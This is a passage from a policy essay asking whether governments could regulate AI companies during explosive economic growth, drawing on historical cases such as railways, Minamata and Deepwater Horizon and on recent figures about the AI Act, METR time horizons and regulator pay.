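where $S$ is the company's size, $C$ is the cost of the precaution per unit of size, $P$ is the chance of an accident without it, and $p$ is the chance that an inspector notices it is missing. Accidents are rare and missing equipment is fairly easy to spot, so the court's penalty has to be much larger.

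For example, suppose the precaution costs $1 million for a company of size 1, the chance of an accident is 5%, and the chance of detection is 50%. Subverting the law costs $50 million for a company of any size.

| Size of company | Court penalty needed | Inspector's fine needed | What works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $20 million | $2 million | Courts or inspectors |
| 10 | $200 million | $20 million | Inspectors only |
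| 30 | $600 million | $60 million | Neither |

At size 10, the company would rather spend $50 million subverting the courts than pay $200 million, but it would rather install the equipment than pay to subvert the inspectors. At size 30, subverting the inspectors also costs less than paying their fine. Glaeser and Shleifer conclude that in this case a government is best off with no rule, because companies would spend money evading it and still cause the same accidents.

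Growth therefore helps regulation at first and later undermines it. In the example, courts fail once a company reaches size 2.5, and inspectors fail at size 25. A company growing by 4% a year would take about 59 years to grow from 2.5 to 25, while one growing by 30% a year would take less than nine. The calculation assumes that subversion never gets harder and that growth makes companies larger, though it might instead create more of them.

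Glaeser and Shleifer describe how American reformers tried to change both government and big business. Professional civil servants were harder for party bosses to control, and voters in some states gained the power to remove judges. Antitrust law aimed to break up companies that had become powerful enough to buy political favours. Similar reforms would have to come much faster during explosive growth.

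If the chance of an accident in the model were 0.1% instead of 5%, the court penalty needed in the first row would rise from $20 million to $1 billion, while the inspector's fine would stay at $2 million. The case for inspection is therefore strong when disasters are rare, as long as inspectors can tell whether the precaution is missing, which they might not be able to do with an AI model.

*Regulation, competition, and the social control of business* objects that companies can subvert regulators as well as courts, so neither is better in general. Glaeser and Shleifer accept that companies can subvert regulators but argue that corrupt judges were the more serious problem around 1900. Their theory also assumes that governments choose efficient rules, and they admit that American reform came years, possibly decades, later than was efficient.

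### American railways, 1887 to 1906

The American economy grew by about 4% a year between 1870 and 1913, and companies grew with it. In 1832, a large but incomplete survey had found only 106 manufacturers with assets above $100,000. By 1917, 278 companies had assets above $20 million. An observer noted in 1888 that one medium-sized Boston railway had three times as many employees as the state of Massachusetts.

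This growth did a lot of damage. By 1900 industrial accidents were killing about 35,000 Americans a year. When a worker died, the family received eight months' pay on average, and about 40% of families received nothing, according to research that Glaeser and Shleifer cite. Farmers and small businesses also complained that railways charged them more than large customers such as Standard Oil, which received secret rebates.

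Congress responded with the Interstate Commerce Act in 1887, a year after the Supreme Court stopped states from regulating railway prices across state borders. The Act required reasonable prices and created a commission to enforce that requirement. But the commission had to ask the courts to enforce its orders, and in 1897 the Supreme Court ruled that the commission had no power to set prices. The railways won 15 of the 16 cases about railway prices that reached the Supreme Court by 1905. In 1892, Richard Olney, a railway lawyer who soon became attorney general, had advised a railway president not to try to get the commission abolished. Olney wrote that the commission satisfied the public's demand for supervision, while the supervision was "almost entirely nominal".

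The Hepburn Act of 1906 gave the commission the power to set maximum prices and made its orders take effect unless a court suspended them. In the same year Congress passed laws on food, medicines and meat inspection. These reforms came during a boom, with the economy growing by almost 9% in 1906.

The economy had already doubled between the two railway laws, so growth doesn't explain why Congress acted in 1906 in particular. Glaeser and Shleifer give several other reasons. More Americans had moved to cities or taken industrial jobs, where they experienced the harm themselves. The Civil War no longer decided how people voted. Cheaper printing had created national magazines that could attack big companies without depending on local advertisers. And Theodore Roosevelt, who became president in 1901, made control of large companies a central part of his programme. Growth had helped to bring about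 the move to cities and industrial jobs and the rise of national magazines, but Roosevelt took office because President McKinley was assassinated.

Visible harm also influenced Congress. Pure food bills had been failing since around 1880. Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle*, which described filthy Chicago meatpacking plants, came out in February 1906, and Congress passed the meat inspection law in June.

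Glaeser and Shleifer say that industry fiercely opposed the new rules, but this is disputed for railways. The historian Gabriel Kolko argued in 1965 that many railway managers wanted federal regulation because it could end price wars among them. Later events give his view some support. The Interstate Commerce Commission, which also regulated trucking from 1935, protected established trucking companies from new competitors for decades. So a regulator can become stronger without becoming more independent of the industry it regulates.

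### The American safety agencies of 1966 to 1972

Between 1966 and 1972, Congress passed more major safety and environmental laws than in any comparable period before. It set safety standards for cars in 1966 and strengthened mine inspection in 1969. In 1970 it passed a much stronger Clean Air Act and created a workplace safety agency. That same year, President Nixon combined several federal offices into the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Congress passed laws on water pollution and dangerous consumer products in 1972.

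These laws came after two decades of strong growth. Crestmont Research's *GDP-Real Growth by Decade* (2025) reports growth of 4.2% a year in the 1950s and 4.5% in the 1960s. This growth raised most workers' wages, unlike the AI growth in most models. The period is the best American case for Friedman's argument. It also fits Inglehart's timing, since the first Americans raised in postwar prosperity were then reaching voting age.

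But almost every law also followed a scandal or disaster. Road deaths had risen from about 33,000 in 1950 to 51,000 in 1966, partly because richer families drove more. Car safety became a political issue after Ralph Nader's book *Unsafe at Any Speed* appeared in 1965 and General Motors hired detectives to investigate his private life. A coal mine explosion in Farmington, West Virginia, killed 78 miners in November 1968. A few months later, about 40,000 miners in the state went on strike over lung disease caused by coal dust. Oil covered beaches in Santa Barbara in 1969, and about 20 million people joined the first Earth Day in April 1970.

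Unions lobbied hard for the workplace law, and competition between the parties strengthened the Clean Air Act. Senator Edmund Muskie, a Democrat whom many expected to run against Nixon in 1972, wrote the Senate bill, and neither politician wanted to look weaker on pollution. The Senate passed the bill 73 to 0.

The timing also shows that growth in a given year mattered less than the long period of growth before it. The economy was in a mild recession for most of 1970, the busiest year for new laws. When growth slowed more seriously after the oil crisis of 1973, Congress gave carmakers extra years to meet the new emission limits but kept the agencies and most of their powers. Once a government has created inspectors and courts have upheld their authority, it is hard to get rid of them, even when the economy slows.

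Some of the harm had been obvious much earlier. In October 1948 smog from a zinc works and a steel mill killed about 20 people in Donora, Pennsylvania. Congress took another 22 years to pass a law with strict national limits on air pollution. Britain acted much faster, although its economy was growing more slowly than America's. After a smog killed thousands of Londoners in December 1952, Parliament passed the Clean Air Act in 1956. The scale and location of the disaster seem to have mattered more than the rate of growth.

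### Minamata and Japan's pollution laws

Japan in the 1960s is the closest historical case to explosive growth, though its economy grew only a third that fast. It grew 10.8% a year, compared with 4.2% in the United States, according to a review of Japan's environmental policy (OECD, 1977). Plastics production rose fiftyfold during the decade, and by the end of it Japan was among the most polluted countries in the world.

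The worst case had begun earlier, in the small city of Minamata. In May 1956 the director of the hospital at a local chemical plant, owned by the company Chisso, reported patients with a severe brain disorder of unknown cause. According to the Japanese Ministry of the Environment's *Lessons from Minamata Disease and Mercury Management in Japan*, researchers at Kumamoto University concluded in July 1959 that the patients had probably been eating fish contaminated with mercury. In November a government council agreed that mercury was the likely cause but did not name its source, and the government dissolved the investigating committee the next day.

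In December Chisso installed equipment to treat its wastewater, and newspapers reported that the problem was being solved, but the equipment couldn't remove the mercury compounds. Chisso also paid patients small sums on condition that they ask for nothing more, even if its plant turned out to be responsible. Public attention faded until 1965, when a second outbreak appeared near another company's plant in Niigata.

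Chisso stopped using the process that produced the mercury in May 1968. The government officially named the company's waste water as the cause of Minamata disease that September, when doing so could no longer affect production. The ministry attributes the delay to the plant's importance for local jobs and tax revenue, and to fears of hurting Japan's rapid growth. This is an example of structural power during fast growth, since Japan's economy was growing by about 10% a year. The delay also cost far more than it saved. A 1991 study cited by the ministry estimates the damage around Minamata Bay at 12.6 billion yen a year, about a hundred times what Chisso had been spending on pollution control.

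Public opinion in Japan changed sharply during the 1960s. Complaints to public bodies about pollution rose from almost none in 1960 to 20,000 in 1966 and more than 60,000 in 1970. One newspaper went from 14 articles a month on pollution to 124 in 1971. The OECD thinks rising incomes explain much of this, because the value people place on clean air and quiet grows faster than their income. But it adds that awareness would have grown less and more slowly without the horrifying diseases that pollution caused. Osaka had restricted polluting factories as early as 1877, when Japan was far poorer, which also suggests that a country doesn't need a particular income to regulate pollution.

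People who objected also had ways to influence the government. Residents and local councils near Mishima and Numazu blocked a planned petrochemical complex in 1963–64. Victims of mercury poisoning, cadmium poisoning and asthma filed four major lawsuits between 1967 and 1969 and won all of them in the early 1970s. Local governments, some run by opposition parties, often set stricter limits than the national government.

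Japan's ruling Liberal Democratic Party was losing voters, and its share of the vote in national elections fell below half in 1967. That year it passed a basic pollution law that required officials to balance parts of pollution control against economic development. Critics attacked that clause, and parliament deleted it in 1970. According to the encyclopedia article *Pollution Diet*, the party came to fear defeat over pollution. In a special session from 24 November to 18 December 1970, parliament passed 14 pollution laws. A national Environment Agency followed in 1971.

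Once the government wanted the laws, it passed them in less than four weeks. The delay since 1956 had come mostly because companies and officials were reluctant to admit the harm. The government backtracked somewhat when growth slowed. Japan's main business federation was attacking parts of the policy by 1976, and in 1978 the government relaxed its limit on nitrogen dioxide, a pollutant from cars and power stations.

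Brazil grew fast without competitive elections. Its economy expanded by around 10% a year between 1968 and 1973, under a military dictatorship that welcomed polluting factories. The industrial city of Cubatão became notorious for its polluted air and for the number of babies born there with severe defects. A serious clean-up began only in 1983, after the boom had ended, under the first directly elected state governor since the 1960s. Comparing Brazil with Japan shows that fast growth alone doesn't produce stronger regulation, but it doesn't prove that elections made the difference, since Japan was also richer.

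### Did growth or war build the postwar state?

The American government could collect taxes and run large agencies far more easily in 1970 than in 1900, and much of this capacity came from war. Federal revenue rose from less than 7% of the economy in 1940 to about 20% in 1944, and it was still about 18% in 1970. About 4 million people paid federal income tax in 1939, and more than 40 million did in 1945. From 1943, employers deducted the tax from wages. This fits Besley and Persson's model, in which a common threat gives rulers a reason to invest in tax collection.

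The economists Alan Peacock and Jack Wiseman described a similar pattern in *The Growth of Public Expenditure in the United Kingdom* (1961). British government spending rose from about 9% of national income in 1890 to about 37% in 1955, mostly in jumps during the two world wars. They argued that voters have a rough idea of how much tax is tolerable, which limits spending in peacetime. During a war, people accept much higher taxes. By the time it ends, they are used to paying them, and politicians can spend the money on other things. Peacock and Wiseman called this the "displacement effect", because civilian spending moves permanently to a higher level. War can also reveal social problems. When officials evacuated poor children from British cities in 1939, many better-off families saw for the first time how unhealthy those children were.

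Later statistical tests of the displacement effect have given mixed results. Some of the higher spending after a war goes on veterans' pensions and interest on war debt, which are late costs of the war and don't make the state more capable. War also explains the jumps in British spending better than it explains the size of rich countries' governments today. Sweden stayed out of both world wars and still built one of the largest governments in the world. In rich countries on average, government spending rose from a little over a quarter of output in 1960 to more than 40% in 1980, a period of peace at home and mostly fast growth.

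In *Taxing the Rich* (2016), a study of 20 countries over two centuries, the political scientists Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage found that governments raised taxes on the rich mainly when they drafted large numbers of men to fight. Neither the spread of voting rights nor rising inequality had the same effect. In the United States, the top rate of income tax rose from 7% in 1913 to 77% in 1918, and reached 94% in 1944. Scheve and Stasavage attribute these increases to a sense that it was fair for the rich to pay more when the government forced the poor to risk their lives and some of the rich made money from the war.

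One difficulty with this explanation is that big wars are expensive, so governments had to tax the rich for revenue as well as fairness. Most of the evidence comes from the two world wars, which coincided with the Russian Revolution and stronger labour movements, and these also frightened governments into taxing wealth. Sweden fought in neither war but still ended up with some of the highest top rates. Top rates can also be misleading, because very few people were subject to them and many of those found ways to avoid them.

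The size of the state may not have mattered much for regulation. The EPA began with a budget of about $1 billion, roughly 0.5% of federal revenue in 1970. If federal revenue had stayed at its 1940 share of the economy, the government would have collected about $70 billion in 1970, and the EPA's budget would have been about 1.4% of that. The government could have afforded the agency either way. Japan's experience was similar. It had lost its war, and the occupying Americans had dismantled its army, but by 1974 it employed about 13,300 officials to control pollution, nearly half of them in municipalities.

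War probably mattered more to taxation than to safety rules, so governments might find it easier to create an AI safety agency than to tax AI profits heavily. Explosive growth would not bring a mass war with it, and democracies have rarely imposed very high taxes on the rich in peacetime. By Scheve and Stasavage's reasoning, though, voters might support high taxes on AI companies, as they did on war profits, if they thought the companies had grown rich through government favours while millions of other people lost their jobs.

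### How much the economy grew before the remedy

The delays look very different at 30% growth. The figures for Japan come from *Output-side Real GDP at chained Purchasing Power Parities for Japan*, a series in FRED, the US Federal Reserve's public database.

| | US railway prices | US air pollution | Mercury in Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Weak law, 1887 | Donora smog, 1948 | Disease reported, 1956 |
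| Effective rules | 1906 | 1970 | 1970 |
| Delay | 19 years | 22 years | 14 years |
| Growth in output during the delay | 2.1 times | 2.3 times | 3.7 times |
| Growth over the same delay at 30% a year | 146 times | 321 times | 39 times |
| Time to match the actual growth at 30% a year | 2.8 years | 3.2 years | 5.0 years |

The last two rows give opposite impressions because they are based on different assumptions about what makes governments act. If governments act a fixed number of years after a harm appears, explosive growth would let an industry become dozens or hundreds of times larger first. If they act once the economy has grown by a certain amount, such growth would bring the remedy within about three to five years.

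Parts of the process would probably speed up. People would get richer sooner, if they shared in the growth, and the harm might become obvious sooner because there would be more of it. Japan's 10% growth may be one reason it took 14 years when the United States took 22, although three cases are far too few to show this. Other parts would not speed up just because the economy did. A generation raised in prosperity would still take almost two decades to reach voting age. The victims of Minamata disease who sued Chisso in 1969 waited until 1973 for a judgment. Americans elect a new House of Representatives every two years, in which time an economy growing at 30% a year would grow by 69%.

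## Could regulators keep up in speed and expertise?

Explosive growth would make slow lawmaking more costly. If a government takes $T$ years to deal with a problem while the economy grows at a rate $g$, output will meanwhile have multiplied by

$$(1+g)^T$$

If a rule takes five years to take effect, the economy grows in that time to 1.1 times its original size at 2% a year, and to 3.7 times at 30%. At 30% growth, a government would have to finish the rule in about four and a half months for it to take effect before the economy grew beyond 1.1 times its original size.

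### Seven years for the EU's AI Act

Most of the dates below come from the European Parliament's *AI Act*, a timeline its researchers updated in October 2026. The last two columns show how large an economy would be on each date if it had grown by 2% or 30% a year since the proposal.

| Step | Date | Years since proposal | At 2% | At 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law enters into force | August 2024 | 3.3 | 1.07 times | 2.4 times |
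| Rules for general-purpose models apply | August 2025 | 4.3 | 1.09 times | 3.1 times |
| Most other rules apply | August 2026 | 5.3 | 1.11 times | 4.0 times |
| Rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring | December 2027 | 6.6 | 1.14 times | 5.7 times |
| Rules for high-risk AI inside regulated products | August 2028 | 7.3 | 1.16 times | 6.8 times |

Legislators took less than half of these seven years to pass the law. The rest is mostly transition periods, which give companies time to comply and governments time to appoint authorities.

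Some of the delay came from technical work. In May 2023 the European Commission asked Europe's standards organisations to write detailed standards for high-risk systems. A company that follows these standards is presumed to comply with the law. The organisations missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first standard in October 2026, 41 months after the request, and are still working on the others.

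The EU postponed its high-risk rules in mid-2026, partly because of the missing standards. Rules for uses such as hiring had been due in August 2026, and those for AI inside products a year later. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the amendments mostly delayed the rules without fixing this.

The EU passed the postponement in about half a year. Institutions can evidently move fast when they agree. Japan's parliament did so on pollution, after officials had taken twelve years to name the cause of Minamata disease. Growth would do little to shorten delays caused by disagreement.

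Narrower laws can also pass faster. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) point out in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* that US states have moved more quickly than the federal government. California's SB 53 requires the largest AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. It took less than nine months from introduction to signature in 2025, or about 20 months counting from the introduction of a stricter bill that the governor vetoed. In 20 months, an economy growing 30% a year would expand by more than half.

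### Models change faster than the economy

A law about AI capabilities goes out of date as models improve, however fast the economy is growing. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, measures this improvement with a "time horizon", which is how long a skilled human would take to do tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., November 2026) reported that AI models' time horizons on METR's largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold each year. The longest time horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and the best public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks. Progress was slower from 2019 to 2025, when time horizons doubled about every seven months (METR, 2026), but even that rate implies growth of almost 50 times between the AI Act's proposal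 and its entry into force.

The world economy, by contrast, is growing by about 3% this year. The two rates can differ so much because a model with twice the time horizon can do some tasks that a model with a shorter one would fail, but it doesn't produce twice as much. The effect on output depends on how valuable those tasks are and what else holds up the work.

Time horizons need careful interpretation, even as a measure of ability. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that increasing the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

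Progress may also be faster on tasks whose answers a computer can check. Epoch AI found that progress had recently accelerated mainly in programming and mathematics, where developers can use such answers to train models. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

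*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares projections from METR's chart with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the projected time horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. With time horizons doubling every 3.6 months, a constant gap of that size would put real work about a year and a half behind the benchmarks. Naam finds that the gap is growing, so the delay could be longer.

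The exact time horizons are uncertain, but this makes little difference to a legislature. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, while one plausible error could change the time horizons by a factor of 2.3. At the current pace, time horizons grow by that factor in about four months, so the error would shift forecasts by only about four months.

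Economic growth matters most for rules about money, such as taxes and damage thresholds. Improvements in the models matter more than growth for rules about dangerous abilities, such as hacking. Those improvements are already very fast even when the economy grows at an ordinary rate.

### Why a boom draws away the best regulators

Faster procedures would help little without people who understand the technology, and a boom can make such people harder for regulators to hire, as it did in finance. The economists Thomas Philippon and Ariell Reshef found that until 1990, Americans in finance earned about as much as people with similar education elsewhere. By 2006 they earned 50% more, and top executives earned 250% more. Pay and skill levels in finance had also been high before 1940, and were lower during the decades of strict regulation that followed. Loose rules may therefore help create the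 pay gap that later makes enforcement harder.

Bond and Glode (2014), in *The Labor Market for Bankers and Regulators*, explain who leaves a regulator in a boom. In their model, people of differing ability can work for a bank or a regulator. They will accept less money to work for the regulator because the job has an extra benefit, such as a sense of public purpose.

In a simplified example, a bank pays $200,000 for a successful year's work and nothing for an unsuccessful one, while the regulator pays $175,000 on the same terms. Everyone values the sense of public purpose at $20,000. The bank then raises its pay by 5%.

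| Employee | Average value of working for the regulator | Average pay at the bank | Bank pay after the rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds in 50% of years | $107,500 | $100,000 | $105,000 |
| Succeeds in 80% of years | $160,000 | $160,000 | $168,000 |

After the rise, the more able employees would be better off at the bank, while the others would still be better off at the regulator. Both groups value a sense of purpose equally, but the more able employees gain more from higher pay for success because they succeed more often.

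In the full model, a boom leaves fewer and less able regulators to watch more bankers, and misconduct increases. A bigger budget wouldn't necessarily solve this, because bankers in the model are more able than regulators even when the regulator's budget is large compared with the banks' profits. In the example, the regulator could attract less able employees for $160,000 per successful year but would have to pay more able ones $175,000, so it would hire the less able if it wanted results as cheaply as possible.

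Bond and Glode show that this can be an efficient use of talent, since able people also do valuable work in banks. In their model, abler people are more likely to succeed at the same task, so a regulator can make up for weaker staff by hiring more of them. Their conclusion is less reassuring for AI, where ten average testers may all miss a flaw that one excellent tester would find.

Evidence on American bank regulators fits the main prediction. Chicago Booth's *How "Revolving Doors" between Banks and Regulators Could Improve Oversight* describes a study covering 25 years and about 35,000 people who had worked for these agencies. On balance, people moved from regulators to banks during booms and in the other direction during downturns. Tracy's *What Drives the Revolving Door Between the Government and Wall Street?* reports that about 64% of those who started at the agencies in 2008 stayed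 at least three years, compared with 88% of those who started in 1988. Workers with more education seemed especially likely to leave.

In Britain, resignations from the Financial Services Authority doubled in the second quarter of 2010, when private companies were hiring again. But the government had also just announced plans to split up the agency, so private hiring was probably not the only reason.

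These moves don't prove that regulators do favours for future employers. In Liberty Street Economics (2015), a blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, the researchers say their data don't fit that theory. They suggest that people join a regulator to learn how complicated rules work and later use that knowledge to get better-paid jobs. If so, stricter AI rules could help an agency recruit, because companies would value its former staff, but the agency would still lose many of the people it trained.

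### Pay at the AI agencies

The pay gap in AI is far larger. In 2025 Britain's AI Security Institute, which had more than 100 technical staff, advertised technical jobs at about £65,000 to £145,000. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly advertised salaries between $300,000 and $500,000 for experienced researchers and engineers, excluding shares. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's share awards averaged about $1.5 million per employee that year, roughly eight times the British institute's top advertised salary.

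In 2024, Congress allowed the US AI Safety Institute, renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025, to spend up to $10 million. Most federal civil servants could earn no more than about $195,000 in 2025. At that salary, the full $10 million would have paid for 51 people, leaving almost nothing for computing power.

The EU's AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025, though some were lawyers and policy officials. It hired many of its technical specialists on temporary contracts under the EU's ordinary pay scales.

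Governments can change their pay scales. Congress has let several financial regulators, including the Securities and Exchange Commission, pay more than other federal agencies do. Matching $1.5 million a year would be much harder politically, even for a government with plenty of money, because a minister would have to explain why a tester earned several times as much as the head of government.

### A test that fell on first use

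The British institute has still done advanced work. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. The institute then built harder simulations. One of them, Zero Energy, took five months to build and simulates the network of a fictional research company, with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. The security firm SpecterOps helped, and the National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

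Britain's AI minister said a UK cybersecurity test had been expected to last until 2027, according to Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts, and its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, on all 11 that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median attempt took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the models ran without the safeguards that normally limit hacking, so the results don't reflect public use. The network also had no human defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start.

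If METR's trend applies to hacking, time horizons grow about 2.6-fold in the five months it takes to build such a test. Designers therefore have to make the test well beyond the abilities of the models they can try it on, and guess how far beyond. An agency could prepare several tests of different difficulty at once. A windfall would cover the cost, but the agency would also need more of the experts who are hardest to hire.

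The institute could run this test because OpenAI gave it an early version of the model. The institute ran it from 10 to 13 November and published the results on 1 December, about two weeks after the launch. The British government had set up the institute without legal power to demand access or stop a release.

Private evaluators depend on cooperation too. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let METR examine how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR had the right to disclose the removal. A government that reads the assessment knows what METR concluded but can't check much of the reasoning.

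The EU has gone further. Since August 2026, the AI Act has let the Commission demand information about general-purpose models, test them and fine companies that don't cooperate. But a legal right to see the evidence would not make up for a lack of expertise. METR noted much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure what it meant.

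### Could AI do the regulators' work?

If AI could do much of the work of an agency's experts, the agency would need fewer of them and might speed up along with the economy. Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025), in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, expect AI to make monitoring much cheaper and to let agencies adjust rules as conditions change. US agencies had already listed more than 1,000 uses of AI in an inventory that began in 2023, including detecting fraud, processing forms and analysing public comments. An AI regulator could use it to check every incident report for omissions, or to repeat a hacking test hundreds of times at $168 an attempt.

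The gain from using AI would depend on how much work people still had to do. An investigation might take 100 hours, with 80 spent on reading and testing and 20 on decisions that the law leaves to officials. If AI did the reading and testing ten times as fast, the investigation would take 28 hours, and the same staff could handle about 3.6 times as many cases. Even if the reading and testing took no time, they could handle only five times as many cases as before. An industry growing by 30% a year would grow fivefold in a little over six years.

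Bullock and colleagues cite a tax department that used AI to find fraudulent companies. Inspectors confirmed that the system had correctly identified firms that did not exist. But the department had no clear procedure for following up, so it acted late or inconsistently, and more warnings would not have helped much.

AI companies can use the same technology, and they have their newest models before the government does. A company could produce more documents than officials can check, even if the officials use AI. Models have also failed to design useful evaluations for METR, which suggests that they can't yet replace the people AI agencies need most. This could change quickly, and if it did, it would be the best reason to expect growth to strengthen regulators. An agency with access to the latest models would then need computing power more than scarce staff, and it could use a windfall to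 buy computing power.

Bullock and colleagues also worry about what governments would do with such tools. They draw on the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who describe freedom as a "narrow corridor" between a state too weak to enforce its laws and one too strong for its citizens to control. AI could make a state overbearing by letting it punish every small offence. In 2022, for example, the American car-safety regulator had Tesla recall software that let cars roll through stop signs. Human drivers often do this at empty junctions, and police officers can choose to ignore it.

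AI could also leave governments with almost no control. Companies and individuals could use it to hide their activities in complicated transactions, or billions of AI agents could do more than officials can follow. Close surveillance and weak oversight could exist in the same country. Governments can easily use AI to monitor drivers and taxpayers, whose activities leave records in public systems, but the most important evidence about an AI model is on its developer's computers. A government might therefore enforce every traffic law and still not know what a company was training.

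### Rules designed for speed

Legislatures can write rules that apply to new models without another vote. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if training it took more than $10^{25}$ computing operations, and it places extra duties on the developers of such models. But a fixed threshold goes out of date. Bullock and colleagues cite a finding that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance has halved about every eight months. At that rate, two years after a government sets a threshold, a developer could match the performance of a model at the threshold with an eighth of the computing power and avoid the extra duties.

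The AI Act therefore gives the Commission delegated power to change the threshold. Parliament and the national governments have three months to object, which they can extend to six. This is much faster than amending the law, but elected legislators can only accept or reject the change. Delegation also doesn't guarantee speed, as the late standards show.

American agencies face an extra obstacle because the Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that they need clear permission from Congress to decide questions of major economic importance. In an AI-driven boom, almost any significant rule for AI companies could raise such a question. Congress would have to delegate authority in precise terms over a technology whose development it can't predict.

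Drug law offers a model for regulating AI in emergencies. Chemists can slightly alter an illegal drug and sell a version that no law covers. Since 1984, the US government has been able to ban new drugs temporarily without completing its usual review. The ban takes effect after 30 days' notice and can now last up to three years. In 2018 the government used this power against a family of drugs related to fentanyl. Congress repeatedly extended that ban before making it permanent in 2025. A similar power over AI could keep a model off the market while an agency tested it. But temporary drug bans considerably reduce accountability. Courts can't review them directly, although people accused of breaking a ban can challenge it at trial.

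The Trump administration acted even faster in June 2026, using existing powers. Ramzanali and Lenhart describe how the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, and how the White House reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit its next release. Informal negotiations ended both restrictions within weeks. The legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman call this "presidential regulation" and consider it less transparent, accountable and stable than ordinary rules. Outsiders cannot easily know what the companies promised in informal talks, or whether a less favoured company would get the same terms.

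Ramzanali and Lenhart would prefer a new expert agency to enforce rules on safety testing, transparency, competition and data protection. It could build knowledge over many years and update detailed rules without waiting for Congress. But unelected officials would make decisions that affect much of the economy, and the industry would have a single agency to try to influence.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has proposed a body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which the American securities industry helps regulate itself. Such a body could draw on the AI industry's experts and wouldn't be limited to civil service pay. Ramzanali and Lenhart object that the financial version works only because it enforces laws passed by Congress, under the supervision of a government agency. An AI version without such laws or supervision would be quick and well informed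 but answerable mainly to AI companies.

Lawmakers can also decide who suffers when a regulator is slow. Delay puts the public at risk if companies may release a model unless someone stops them, but it holds up the companies if they need permission first. The United States has used both rules for new medicines. From 1938, a company could generally sell a new medicine 60 days after applying unless the government objected. Since 1962, it has had to wait for approval.

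The second approach doesn't require a fast regulator, but it puts strong pressure on the regulator to speed up. As drug reviews grew longer, companies and patients complained that useful medicines were arriving too late. In 1992 Congress let the Food and Drug Administration charge companies fees and hire more reviewers. Typical review times for new drugs fell from about two years to about one, and the agency now gets nearly half its budget from fees paid by the companies it regulates.

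## Which arrangements keep a windfall from compromising oversight?

A government that earns money from an industry has a reason to let it grow. This conflict of interest is sharpest when one agency both collects the money and enforces the safety rules, as the US Minerals Management Service (MMS) did from 1982. It leased the seabed to oil companies and collected their payments, but it also approved their drilling plans and inspected their rigs. In April 2010 one of those rigs, Deepwater Horizon, exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing eleven workers and causing a leak of more than four million barrels of oil.

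### The agency that collected the oil money

In January 2011, the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling traced the explosion to mistakes by three companies but also blamed the regulator, the Minerals Management Service (MMS). Demand for lease revenue and pressure from the industry had often together led MMS to put faster drilling ahead of safety. Under several presidents, MMS tried to make companies adopt documented safety-management systems, but the industry objected, and MMS adopted the rule only in September 2010, five months after the explosion. MMS's budget for leasing and regulation shrank or stayed flat for twenty years while deepwater oil production boomed.

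Bob Graham, the commission's co-chair, said three former MMS directors had described how revenue consistently came before safety. MMS paid out about $11 billion in 2009, which was roughly 0.5% of federal revenue and less than a tenth of what corporate tax raised. According to E&E News' *Spill panel releases offshore drilling recommendations* (2011), Graham called the agency's receipts the second-largest source of federal revenue after income tax, which was a large exaggeration. So revenue seems to have distorted the agency's work even though the government as a whole hardly depended on that money.

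The conflict over revenue doesn't fully explain MMS's failures, though. Oil companies also blocked new rules for valuing the oil they paid royalties on, and a drafting mistake in some leases cost the public tens of billions of dollars. An agency that cared mainly about revenue should have done better on both. MMS was short of money and engineers, and it often lost to the industry on revenue as well as safety.

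In May 2010 the interior secretary, Ken Salazar, ordered the agency split up. A separate office took over royalties that year, and in 2011 one new bureau took over leasing and another safety. Graham and the other co-chair, William Reilly, complained that the divisions of the renamed agency still reported to the same senior official, according to ENR's *Oil-Spill Panel Seeks Industry, Federal Actions*. Their commission asked for an independent safety agency with better-paid engineers and a director appointed for five or six years, but Congress never created one.

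In July 2026 Salazar's successor Doug Burgum merged the leasing and safety bureaus again, keeping only royalty collection separate. In its order, *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration*, the Department of the Interior argues that the two bureaus duplicated each other's management, and that companies' failures, not the structure of MMS, caused the 2010 disaster. The commission did blame the companies, but it also called for fundamental reform of the regulator's structure. The rules adopted after the disaster remain in force. Senior Democrats have asked Congress's watchdog to investigate the merger (Rep. Jared Huffman's office, *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization*, 2026). The merger is too recent to have had a measurable effect on accidents.

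### Norway's separate safety agency

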